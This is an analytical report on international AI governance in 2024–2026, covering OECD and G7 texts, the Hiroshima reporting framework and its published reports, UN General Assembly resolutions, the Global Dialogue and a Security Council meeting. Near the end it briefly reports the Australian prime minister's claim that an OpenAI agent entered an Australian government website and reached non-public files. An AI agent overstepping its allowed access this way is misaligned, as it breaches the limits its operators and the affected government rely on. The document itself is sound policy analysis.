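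Russell's hope resembles the gradual approach that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. An essential part of that approach is that newcomers accept the commitments the first members have already made. New Zealand did this when it joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, but the later summit hosts wrote new texts instead of seeking more signatures for the old one. Each summit therefore negotiated afresh with a larger and different group of governments, and the states that had agreed on testing in 2023 could not veto weaker wording in 2026.

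## What the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe have agreed on advanced AI

The OECD and the G7 have kept the texts they agreed in 2019 and 2023 and added to them through changes of American president, whereas each AI summit has replaced the previous summit's text with a new one. Their record only partly supports the common argument that their members, mostly rich democracies, should find it easier to agree with each other than with China or Russia. Members have agreed on a questionnaire about how companies manage the risks of advanced AI, and more than 40 organisations have filled it in. They have found it much harder to agree on energy use, legal duties for developers and access to the most capable models, where the American and European governments often want different things.

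### The OECD's principles and what grew out of them

The OECD Council adopted the AI Principles by mutual agreement, as part of a Recommendation that is not legally binding. States that adhere to the Recommendation agree to promote, implement and follow it, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a law-firm guide to AI rules.

Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations cover government policy, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. In 2024, members added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. Neither the principles nor the recommendations specify a test or a threshold, so a government can adhere without changing its laws.

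The Principles have mattered more as a base for other work. The G7 drew on them for its code of conduct for AI developers, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), now part of the OECD's work, still treats them as its foundation. At the partnership's council meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, ministers discussed a work plan that included data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, and a policy toolkit that the partnership would write with non-member countries. The co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026) contains no new commitment to regulate. Most of the plan is research and advice, which the OECD's permanent staff can produce without governments agreeing on regulation.

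Of this work, incident reporting bears most directly on safety. Governments cannot compare harms from AI across countries if each counts different events. California's law requires public reporting of incidents in four categories of risk. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have coordinated their definitions, because different methods could undermine comparison even between two states.

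The OECD has a taxonomy of AI incidents and is working with GPAI on a common reporting framework. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important safety infrastructure to develop for advanced AI. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he also thought the framework could develop into an international response centre. That would be a much bigger step than a shared taxonomy, because it would need governments and companies to hand over information while an incident was still going on.

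### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including assessing and managing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information. A company could endorse the code without giving outsiders any way to find out what it had done, so the G7 turned to monitoring.

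In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento committed to advancing the code. Their digital working group then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations applied it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). G7 leaders backed a reporting framework at their Apulia summit that June. The OECD tested a version in mid-2024 and launched the framework in February 2025.

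An organisation answers every question, attests that its answers are accurate, and does so again at least once a year. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work. The OECD then publishes the full report without assessing whether the answers are true. It can ask for supporting information in private, and can remove an organisation from its list of participants if the organisation has given false information or acted contrary to its own report.

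An organisation can submit a report only if it is based in a state that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that has adhered to the OECD's AI Recommendation. Around fifty states qualify, but China is not one of them. A Chinese developer that wanted to answer the same questions as OpenAI therefore could not submit a report from China, even though its models may pose the risks that the questions cover.

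The OECD publishes the reports with each organisation's country. A count of them at the end of November 2026 gives the following totals.

| Country of the reporting organisation | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Britain and Italy | 0 | 0 |
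| Countries outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Companies seem to take part where their government promotes the process. Japan started it and has supplied more reports than any other country. France went from no reports to ten in the year of its G7 presidency. But no organisation based in Italy has filed a report, even though Italy's presidency commissioned the questionnaire. G7 membership evidently gives a country's companies little reason to report, though it allows them to.

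Some of the companies whose models matter most have reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did so in both years, and Google did so in 2025. An American entry without a company name in the 2026 list is probably Google's too. Meta and xAI, both American, and the French developer Mistral did not report in either year.

The first reports were hard to compare. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the 20 organisations that had reported when it was written, and five more reported before the end of 2025. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, described wide variation among the 20, which came partly from the form's loose structure. One company could describe its testing in detail while another gave a general account of its values.

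The OECD tried to fix this with version 2.0, which it launched in Paris on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only deploy AI, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also takes account of AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing their methods from scratch. The OECD (2026) said the simpler format was meant particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

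More organisations have since reported, but most of them, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt, do not develop advanced AI. The most notable new model developer is the Canadian company Cohere. Such reports may well help a bank or hospital choose software, but they add little to governments' knowledge of the most capable models, which the code was originally meant to improve.

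In May, the OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new form, but only about 20 of them had a new report on its site by the end of November. Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank were among those without one. By then, Amazon's last report was 13 months old and SoftBank's was 19 months old, although the rules require a new one every 12 months.

Even with a complete set of reports, outsiders would still depend on what companies chose to disclose. At a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants complained that they could see little of the leading developers' internal practices beyond published safety documents. Some suggested deciding which information should be public and which should go only to institutions and evaluators. The Hiroshima framework mostly covers the public information. The OECD tells organisations to leave confidential information out of their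 reports, so the details of a dangerous capability or an unfixed security flaw would not normally appear there.

A published report is still useful because it puts a company's specific claims on record. A developer might say that it tests models in a certain way before release. If it doesn't, a journalist or former employee can point that out. The framework's value depends a good deal on whether people outside the OECD read the reports, and on how much the companies mind being contradicted.

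The process has also gained supporters beyond the seven governments that wrote the code. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, an academic article, Japan launched a Friends Group in May 2024 with the support of 49 countries and regions. This resembles the gradual approach that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended, but the new supporters commit to very little, because the code is voluntary and its duties fall on companies. The article proposes strengthening the code with common terms, ways for people to seek redress for harm from AI, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.

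### Silence at Évian

G7 digital ministers met in Paris the day after version 2.0 of the framework was launched. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they commended the revised framework and called it a key platform for making approaches to AI risk more coherent. Less than three weeks later, G7 leaders adopted nine texts at their Évian meeting. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima Process in any of them.

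In the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, including those for the financial system. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information-sharing and identify best practices, "as appropriate". In these requests, the leaders treat advanced AI mainly as a financial and security problem and give the code of conduct no role.

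*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reported that G7 leaders at Évian had agreed to data-sharing, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. These measures come from the leaders' call on protecting children online, which presented them as a way to evaluate the effect of AI on minors' safety. The leaders did not agree to common evaluations of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

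The G7 leaders' attention to the Hiroshima Process had been declining for two years. At Apulia in 2024, they committed to developing the reporting framework, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. At Kananaskis in 2025, they named the Friends Group in a list of development initiatives, and at Évian they did not mention the process.

This matters because the G7 has no charter that obliges the next host to continue the last one's work. A project survives if leaders or ministers keep asking for it, and a request from leaders carries more weight with both companies and officials. France had invited executives to Évian from several developers that submit reports and from two that do not, Meta and Mistral. The leaders therefore had a chance to ask those two for reports in person, and a line in the summit texts would have supported the request.

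However, the omission is easy to overstate. None of the nine texts was devoted to AI, and the leaders had wars, an Ebola outbreak and trade imbalances to deal with. The ministers' endorsement still stands. The work also continued without the leaders. The OECD published 31 new reports on a single day in October, although some of the companies behind them had made their pledges before the summit. The omission may matter only when the OECD needs more than routine support, for example to persuade a reluctant developer to take part or to introduce verification.

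French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to go further than voluntary reporting. At his closing *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), he described GPAI as the G7's first step towards international regulation and called for better regulation of the most capable models. He said governments had agreed to work on a platform where democracies could set common standards and share information about security risks. He also announced a ministerial meeting for September. His description suggests he thought the existing bodies were inadequate for this, even though the OECD and GPAI already bring most of the relevant democracies together.

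### A treaty and a network of testers

The Council of Europe made its AI convention a treaty, which ministers adopt and each state then decides whether to ratify. A reluctant government can stay out without stopping the others, so its opposition reduces the number of states covered but need not make the terms less strict.

The non-European states that helped to draft the convention, such as the United States, have the right to join it, which gave the European governments a reason to take their objections seriously. But these states are not obliged to ratify it. If the Europeans soften a clause to attract an outside power and that power stays out, the treaty is weaker and binds no additional state. Under the G7's consensus rule, the same concession would at least have secured that government's agreement to the text.

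The network of AI safety institutes avoids most of these difficulties by leaving policy aside, so its members can compare testing methods without agreeing on what the law should require. In May 2026 the G7 ministers announced discussions that would include the network's members and the OECD, aimed at making risk assessments easier to compare. If two institutes measure the same danger differently, one may clear a model that the other considers risky, and neither government can rely on the other's result.

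The network depends on what each member can learn about AI models in its own country, and American policy on this has become less predictable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 created a separate voluntary scheme, under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. They found it unclear whether the scheme would connect to the Center's evaluations. If most of the early access goes to security agencies, the Center's testers may be able to discuss less with their counterparts abroad.

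The language of these bodies has also shifted. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The OECD (2026) still described its aim as "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI when it announced version 2.0 of the reporting framework. The G7 ministers met a day later and wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy", using "safe" only in connection with children.

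Neither change proves that members care less about the underlying risks. The ministers named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons as possible misuses of AI. The new words also fit the Trump administration's preference for talking about innovation and security, although the declaration does not show who asked for them. The older vocabulary has not disappeared, since the co-chairs of GPAI's council used "safe, secure and trustworthy" in February. Changing a word is an easy way to keep a government involved, but it may cause problems if officials later disagree about whether their remit covers a loss of human control over an AI system, rather than an attack by a human adversary.

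### Where the United States and Europe parted

Energy was the clearest dispute at the Paris ministerial. France wanted a stronger text on the environmental effects of data centres, but American reservations made the result less ambitious, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. The French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, presented even Washington's acknowledgement of the subject as progress. She conceded that expecting precise and robust action from the United States would be "highly ambitious", as quoted in CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

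The ministers' wording supports this. They recognised that digital technologies use growing amounts of energy and natural resources, but that part of the declaration does not contain the words "climate", "emissions" or "sustainable". In response, they agreed to strengthen voluntary sharing of knowledge. They "note" France's survey of good practices, a weaker verb than the "commend" they used for the Hiroshima framework. The published passage on energy systems also contains two stray closing brackets. Negotiators usually put square brackets around wording they have not yet agreed, so these may remain from a disagreement over the text.

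A more serious split came on 12 June, three days before the Évian summit, when the US government, citing national security, imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls blocked access by any foreign national, according to Euronews (2026). Anthropic abruptly disabled both models to comply, and Bitter describes the shutdown as worldwide.

The controls made no exception for allies. French and Japanese customers lost access just as Chinese ones would have, despite their countries' decades of shared membership with the United States in the G7 and the OECD. European officials had worried for some time about an American "kill switch", Washington's ability to cut them off from technology their economies depended on. The G7 had no procedure requiring the United States to consult its partners first.

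At Évian the other members responded by seeking wider access to American models, and reports after the summit described a US-led coalition with a "trusted partner" programme. These other members also continued to invest in their own technology. Bitter notes that the leaders' session with AI executives included the head of a leading company from every G7 country, plus one from India, and he reads the guest list as a sign that none of them wanted to depend on the United States. Seeking American access and building alternatives can conflict, because a government that expects to have a good alternative soon has less reason to accept American conditions.

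The disagreement over regulation is older and partly a matter of law. The June order in the United States expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval of models before release. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its transparency requirements took effect on 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which narrowed the gap with the United States. The Hiroshima questionnaire is compatible with both approaches because it neither requires a law nor replaces one.

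European law may also influence American companies without their government's agreement. Hersey found that organisations often cited EU legislation in their first Hiroshima reports when explaining how they governed AI. A company that sells in Europe has to prepare for those rules and can reuse the work in a voluntary report. Some of the alignment in the reports may therefore come from the size of the European market, and would exist without the G7.

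The common positions that the G7 reached in 2026 have a similar pattern.

| Subject | What members agreed | What they left to each government |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on AI risk | Support for the revised Hiroshima framework | Whether companies must report |
| Children online | Common principles and a call by leaders for safer design | The law on age checks and privacy |
| Open models | Shared terms for degrees of openness | Whether to restrict the release of a model |
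| Energy and resources | Recognition of the strain on power grids; voluntary sharing of practices | Targets and reporting duties |
| Cyber risks of advanced AI | More information-sharing among experts | Who may use the models |

Child protection was the easiest subject to agree on because governments on both sides of the Atlantic had domestic reasons to act. Even so, the leaders tied age checks and privacy to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, uses almost the same wording, so like-minded governments evidently still need that escape clause.

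### How much of the agreement comes from shared values?

The best evidence for the argument for like-minded groups is that the Hiroshima Process has lasted. The Biden administration helped create it. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, but in May 2026 it joined the other G7 ministers in commending the process's reporting framework. No summit declaration has received similar support from a later American government. The process has also produced something concrete that major developers have put their names to.

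But shared values are only one possible reason for the process's success. It requires nothing of governments that would be politically difficult at home, and the OECD has staff who keep it running when political interest declines, which the summits lack. The same members, with the same values, agreed on little about energy or access to models, where a real agreement would have restricted what one of them could do. This suggests that the process succeeded more because it required little of governments and had a permanent secretariat than because its members were similar, though there are too few cases to be sure.

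The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts the commitments that G7 leaders make in their summit texts. At Charlevoix in 2018, the leaders made 24 on AI, 21 of which dealt with its risks. At Kananaskis in 2025, they made 47 and deliberately shifted the emphasis away from risks, under the title "AI for Prosperity". Both summits had the same members, with Canada as host and Donald Trump as American president.

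Something other than membership must explain the change. The commercial stakes grew enormously in the seven years between the two summits, and governments could make promises about the dangers of AI much more easily when hardly any company was selling it to the public. The number of commitments also rose and fell in between, with one in 2019, none in 2020, six in 2023 and 25 in 2024. A vague promise counts the same as a precise one in these totals, so they are better evidence of what leaders wanted to talk about than of how much they agreed to do.

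Similar governments seem to benefit from meeting without China. They can discuss how to keep authoritarian states from getting advanced models, which Macron named as an aim, and their testing offices can more readily share results that involve national security. These advantages are greatest where members face the same outside threat. They do little to settle disputes when members compete with each other or when one member controls a technology the others need. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and as host it will have the most influence over whether leaders return to the Hiroshima Process.

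## What the United Nations has agreed on advanced AI

The members of the United Nations have agreed to help poorer countries build AI capacity, to appoint a panel of scientists and to hold a yearly meeting on AI governance. They have agreed on very little about advanced AI in particular. The General Assembly adopted its four main texts on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025, all without a vote, so the United States and China let them all pass. No smaller body has a comparable record of agreement between the two, but this agreement required wording that neither government would find hard to accept.

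### Two resolutions adopted without a vote

The United States led the negotiations on the first resolution, 78/265. The draft it submitted, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors, not including China. By adoption it had 124, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The American representative said her government had engaged with more than 120 countries on the text, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

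China led the second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311, 2024). It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

| | American-led resolution (78/265) | Chinese-led resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
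| Main subject | Safe AI in the service of sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights |
| Testing | Encouragement to test for risks before deployment | Only a mention, as one stage in a system's life |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
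| Follow-up | Further discussion | A report by the Secretary-General on developing countries' difficulties |

The two resolutions differ somewhat in emphasis, but both call for closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries and describe the desired systems as "safe, secure and trustworthy". Each country left out the subjects on which the other would have refused to agree.

The American-led resolution contains the stronger language on human rights, but it does not name any practice that a particular government would have to give up. It does not contain the words "surveillance", "censorship" or "democracy". A government accused of using AI against its critics can support the resolution and still maintain that its systems comply with the law.

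The Chinese-led resolution does not mention export controls, sanctions or chips, although American measures in all three areas were among China's main grievances. Its closest reference is a line expressing concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder innovation and cooperation. China can read that as a criticism of the American measures, and the United States can accept it because it considers them lawful. After the adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, directly criticised a proposed US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips, ABC News reported.

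Some of the shared wording probably suits the United States and China for different reasons. The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" leaves American companies free to refuse technology transfers. Both resolutions call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which a Chinese diplomat can quote against export controls and an American one against barriers to foreign companies. Both also defer repeatedly to national priorities, though neither mentions sovereignty, a favourite theme of Chinese diplomacy.

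Both also exclude military AI. The Assembly deals with that separately through its disarmament committee, which produced a resolution on *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) that December.

Advanced AI appears only once in the two resolutions, in a clause of the American-led one that encourages the organisations involved in AI to share information about benefits and risks. Four months earlier, at Bletchley, the United States and China had signed a warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but neither resolution contains anything similar. One possible reason is that the Assembly includes 165 more states than Bletchley did, but the subject had also changed. Britain had invited governments to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, whereas the resolutions' sponsors wanted support from countries whose main concern was development.

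China's acceptance of the wording on testing is more surprising, because China had taken no part in the Bletchley statement on external tests of advanced models. The resolution it co-sponsored encourages measures to test AI systems before deployment, but only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. It does not specify who should do the testing, so a developer could satisfy it by checking its own model in private.

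The sponsors could have put a stricter text to a vote, but it would not have bound any government. The main value of an Assembly resolution on AI is as evidence that every government accepts the wording, and the sponsors would have lost that by holding a vote.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is stricter than newer UN texts on one subject, as it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China, a UNESCO member, accepted this. The United States had no part in the adoption because it had left UNESCO in 2018 and did not return until 2023.

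That counts against the idea that texts become weaker on rights when China takes part and the United States does not. The most likely explanation is that the Recommendation constrains governments little, since it isn't binding and a state can deny that its own monitoring counts as mass surveillance. UNESCO has, however, given governments a practical method for examining whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI, and another for assessing a system's effects before they use it. In the 2024 resolution, the General Assembly only took note of the Recommendation and these tools, which is about the weakest acknowledgement a UN text can give.

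World leaders then adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a long package of promises on development, security and UN reform. The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. Its main result for AI was the decision to create two institutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and to settle the details later.

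The Pact's adoption also shows that the Assembly can adopt a text without a vote even when some members object to it. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. In the Assembly, unlike in the G7 or BRICS, a large majority can decline to reopen a text when an objector has little support.

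### How the Assembly designed the Global Dialogue

Member states negotiated the details from January to August 2025. The resulting resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established both the UN Panel and the Dialogue.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend alongside companies, academics and campaigners, and the panel presents its annual report. The resolution lists seven subjects:

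- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to develop and use AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The first and sixth give governments plenty of room to discuss advanced AI, though the resolution does not single it out. The resolution excludes military AI, and the negotiators tightened this exclusion over successive drafts. In the third revised draft, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) dates to 24 June, they wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" the non-military domain. In the fourth, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*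 (2025), they extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and this wording remained in the final text.

The exclusion is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. The same model can write software for a bank and help an army plan a cyberattack, but the Dialogue may discuss only the bank's use. It can presumably consider whether criminals might use a model to make a weapon, since that is not a military use, but it may not discuss the military rivalry between the leading powers.

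The Dialogue ends with a summary of the discussion, not a negotiated declaration. Two co-chairs write the summary, and no government has to approve it. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

A summary avoids the usual way large meetings fail. If delegates had been negotiating a text, they would have spent the two days on wording, and any government could have threatened to object. Companies and campaigners would probably have had to wait outside. A summary also lets a government attend without worrying that it will have to sign something or explain a refusal, a consideration for the United States after the Paris summit.

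The Assembly gave up commitment from governments. They never promised to follow the summary, so they are free to ignore it, and nobody can cite it as the position of the UN's members. The co-chairs also have a good deal of discretion over what counts as agreement.

An earlier draft proposed more ambitious next steps. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from a civil-society project that follows digital diplomacy, reports that under the third revision the President of the Assembly would have appointed officials to lead consultations on an AI governance resolution. Negotiators removed this provision in the fourth revision on 17 July. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities. A resolution would not have been binding either, but each state would have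 had to accept it or object publicly. Common understandings have no settled status in UN practice, so governments can decide later how much weight to give them.

The published drafts do not show who wanted the change. The speeches at the adoption on 26 August 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, give some idea of the main groups' priorities. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its demands for capacity-building and real participation. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of non-governmental participants.

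The United States did not object to the AI resolution, although that same morning it asked for a recorded vote on another text, about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. Its silence suggests that the Trump administration would tolerate a discussion forum with no negotiated outcome, even if it had no enthusiasm for one.

### The first session, in Geneva

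The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both UN ambassadors. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports Tammsaar's hope that the Dialogue would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", apparently a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter.

More than 3,000 people took part in the Global Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Soon after the meeting, the co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reported more than 4,200 from over 170 countries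 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). The totals may differ because some include people who followed online.

Even so, attendance was far broader than at any of the smaller bodies. In 2024, the UN's advisory body counted seven initiatives, and 118 states took part in none of them. If nearly all of the 163 delegations came from UN members, at least 85 or so must have come from those 118 states.

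The seniority of the delegations is harder to judge. The 163 countries sent a little over 60 ministers between them, so about 100 delegations must have come without one. The headline figures do not show how senior the United States' representatives were, which would indicate the Dialogue's importance to Washington better than total attendance does.

The organisers grouped the discussions under four themes: AI's opportunities and implications; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. Open models and the compatibility of national rules, two of the Assembly's seven subjects, had no separate theme, but speakers could still raise them in these discussions. Costa Rica, for example, suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). This would include shared terminology,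 comparable risk categories and incident reports that officials could compare across countries.

The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, sets them out:

| Area | What the co-chairs observed |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and effects | AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access |
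| Divides | Differences in computing power, data and skills affect who can develop, govern and benefit from AI; investment and cooperation are essential |
| Human rights | Respect for rights, and especially the protection of children, matters throughout a system's life |
| Cooperation | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone; the UN offers a distinctive place to meet |

Safety was one of the four themes but not one of the four areas of convergence. The list contains nothing about testing models, reporting incidents or keeping advanced systems under human control. Yet most groups other than governments had put safety first in their submissions. The panel had also warned a week earlier that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities.

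Most of the list repeats what the Assembly accepted in 2024. The main addition is protecting children from harm by AI, which neither of that year's resolutions covered. G7 ministers and leaders found the same subject easiest to agree on in 2026, so it seems popular with governments whatever the body's membership.

The need for consensus can't fully explain why the summary is mild. No government could veto the text, so the co-chairs were free to record that many participants wanted stricter rules and that a few did not. But they were looking for convergence, which led them to focus on points that nobody disputed, and they had good reason to keep reluctant governments involved for the next session. A body can apparently produce consensus language without a consensus rule if the people writing the text will need everyone's goodwill later.

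At a meeting that the Global Network Initiative helped organise immediately after the Dialogue, participants asked for more transparency about how the Dialogue's agenda and inputs are developed. The request has some merit, because two ambassadors decide what the world's governments have nearly agreed on.

Chatham House identified a different result, a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions go ahead on particular problems. It judged that this could not impose binding limits on the United States or China, and would work best for technical compatibility among other countries. Such compatibility would help a small country whose companies want to sell abroad without repeating every safety test. The inability to bind the United States and China is a serious limitation for advanced AI, because so much of it comes from those two countries.

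### New York in May 2027 and the mandate after it

The second session, due in New York in May 2027, will be a harder test than Geneva because its co-chairs must try to agree on common understandings with governments. The resolution sets no rule for how to decide on these. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as the Assembly usually does, any determined government could block the text or limit it to very general wording.

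The results are meant to inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. During that review, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the terms of reference of both the Dialogue and the Panel. The resolution sets no end date for the annual meetings but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. It doesn't specify what would happen if the Assembly made no decision.

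Support for continuing the Dialogue seems fairly wide. According to ITU, more than 500 of the roughly 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting called for it to go on after July. However, submissions come from people who care enough to write, and those people don't fund the Dialogue. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions for the rest, including travel for delegates from developing countries.

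António Guterres, who has promoted the Dialogue as Secretary-General, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor cannot abolish it alone, because it is based on an Assembly resolution, but Chatham House warned that the UN could give it lower priority. The United States can still attend the Dialogue, but its withdrawal from UNESCO will give it less say over one of the agencies that organise it. UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for the first session with ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

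### The Security Council's meeting

The Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses. The Security Council is responsible for international peace and security, and it is the only UN body whose decisions can bind every member state. Just 15 of those states sit on the Council, and any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened a high-level meeting on AI on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. This time the invited speakers included the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, also spoke.

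Their requests were more specific than anything the Assembly has adopted. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring what advanced models can do and for fast incident reporting. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and called for ways to verify what advanced models can do. He also wanted international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

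Governments disagreed about whether the UN should make rules for AI. Barrot urged states to write them together within the UN framework. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that "this body and others like it" should share best practices to build domestic capacity instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. President Trump had said much the same to the General Assembly the day before. China's Fu Cong called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight given to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls and any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

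The American position had changed greatly since March 2024, when the US representative introduced the first resolution by saying that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". But it is compatible with the Global Dialogue as the Assembly designed it, because sharing best practices is one of the purposes in the Dialogue's mandate. Russia's insistence on a purely intergovernmental process is less compatible with that design, since companies and campaigners take part in the Dialogue's plenary.

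Britain took a broad view of the Security Council's role. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the Council "was founded to address the greatest collective challenges of our time", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wanted a single set of global principles and standards, but promised to pursue them through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. A former OECD official noted in IPS Journal that many members were more cautious and said the Council should not impinge on other UN bodies working on AI. She also complained that the Council's mandate had kept jobs, inequality and other social effects out of the discussion. The UN has therefore roughly divided the subject between the Dialogue, whose remit excludes the military side, and the Council, whose remit excludes much of the civilian side.

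RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development. The meeting therefore created no new obligations for any state or company.

That day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files. The speakers' proposals on incident reporting might have been meant for cases like this. Neither of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions obliges a company or government to tell another country about such incidents, though the American-led one encourages ways for users and outsiders to report problems. The United States and China had been discussing a system for notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders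 warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That arrangement would not by itself give Australia, or any of the UN's other 190 members, a right to be told.

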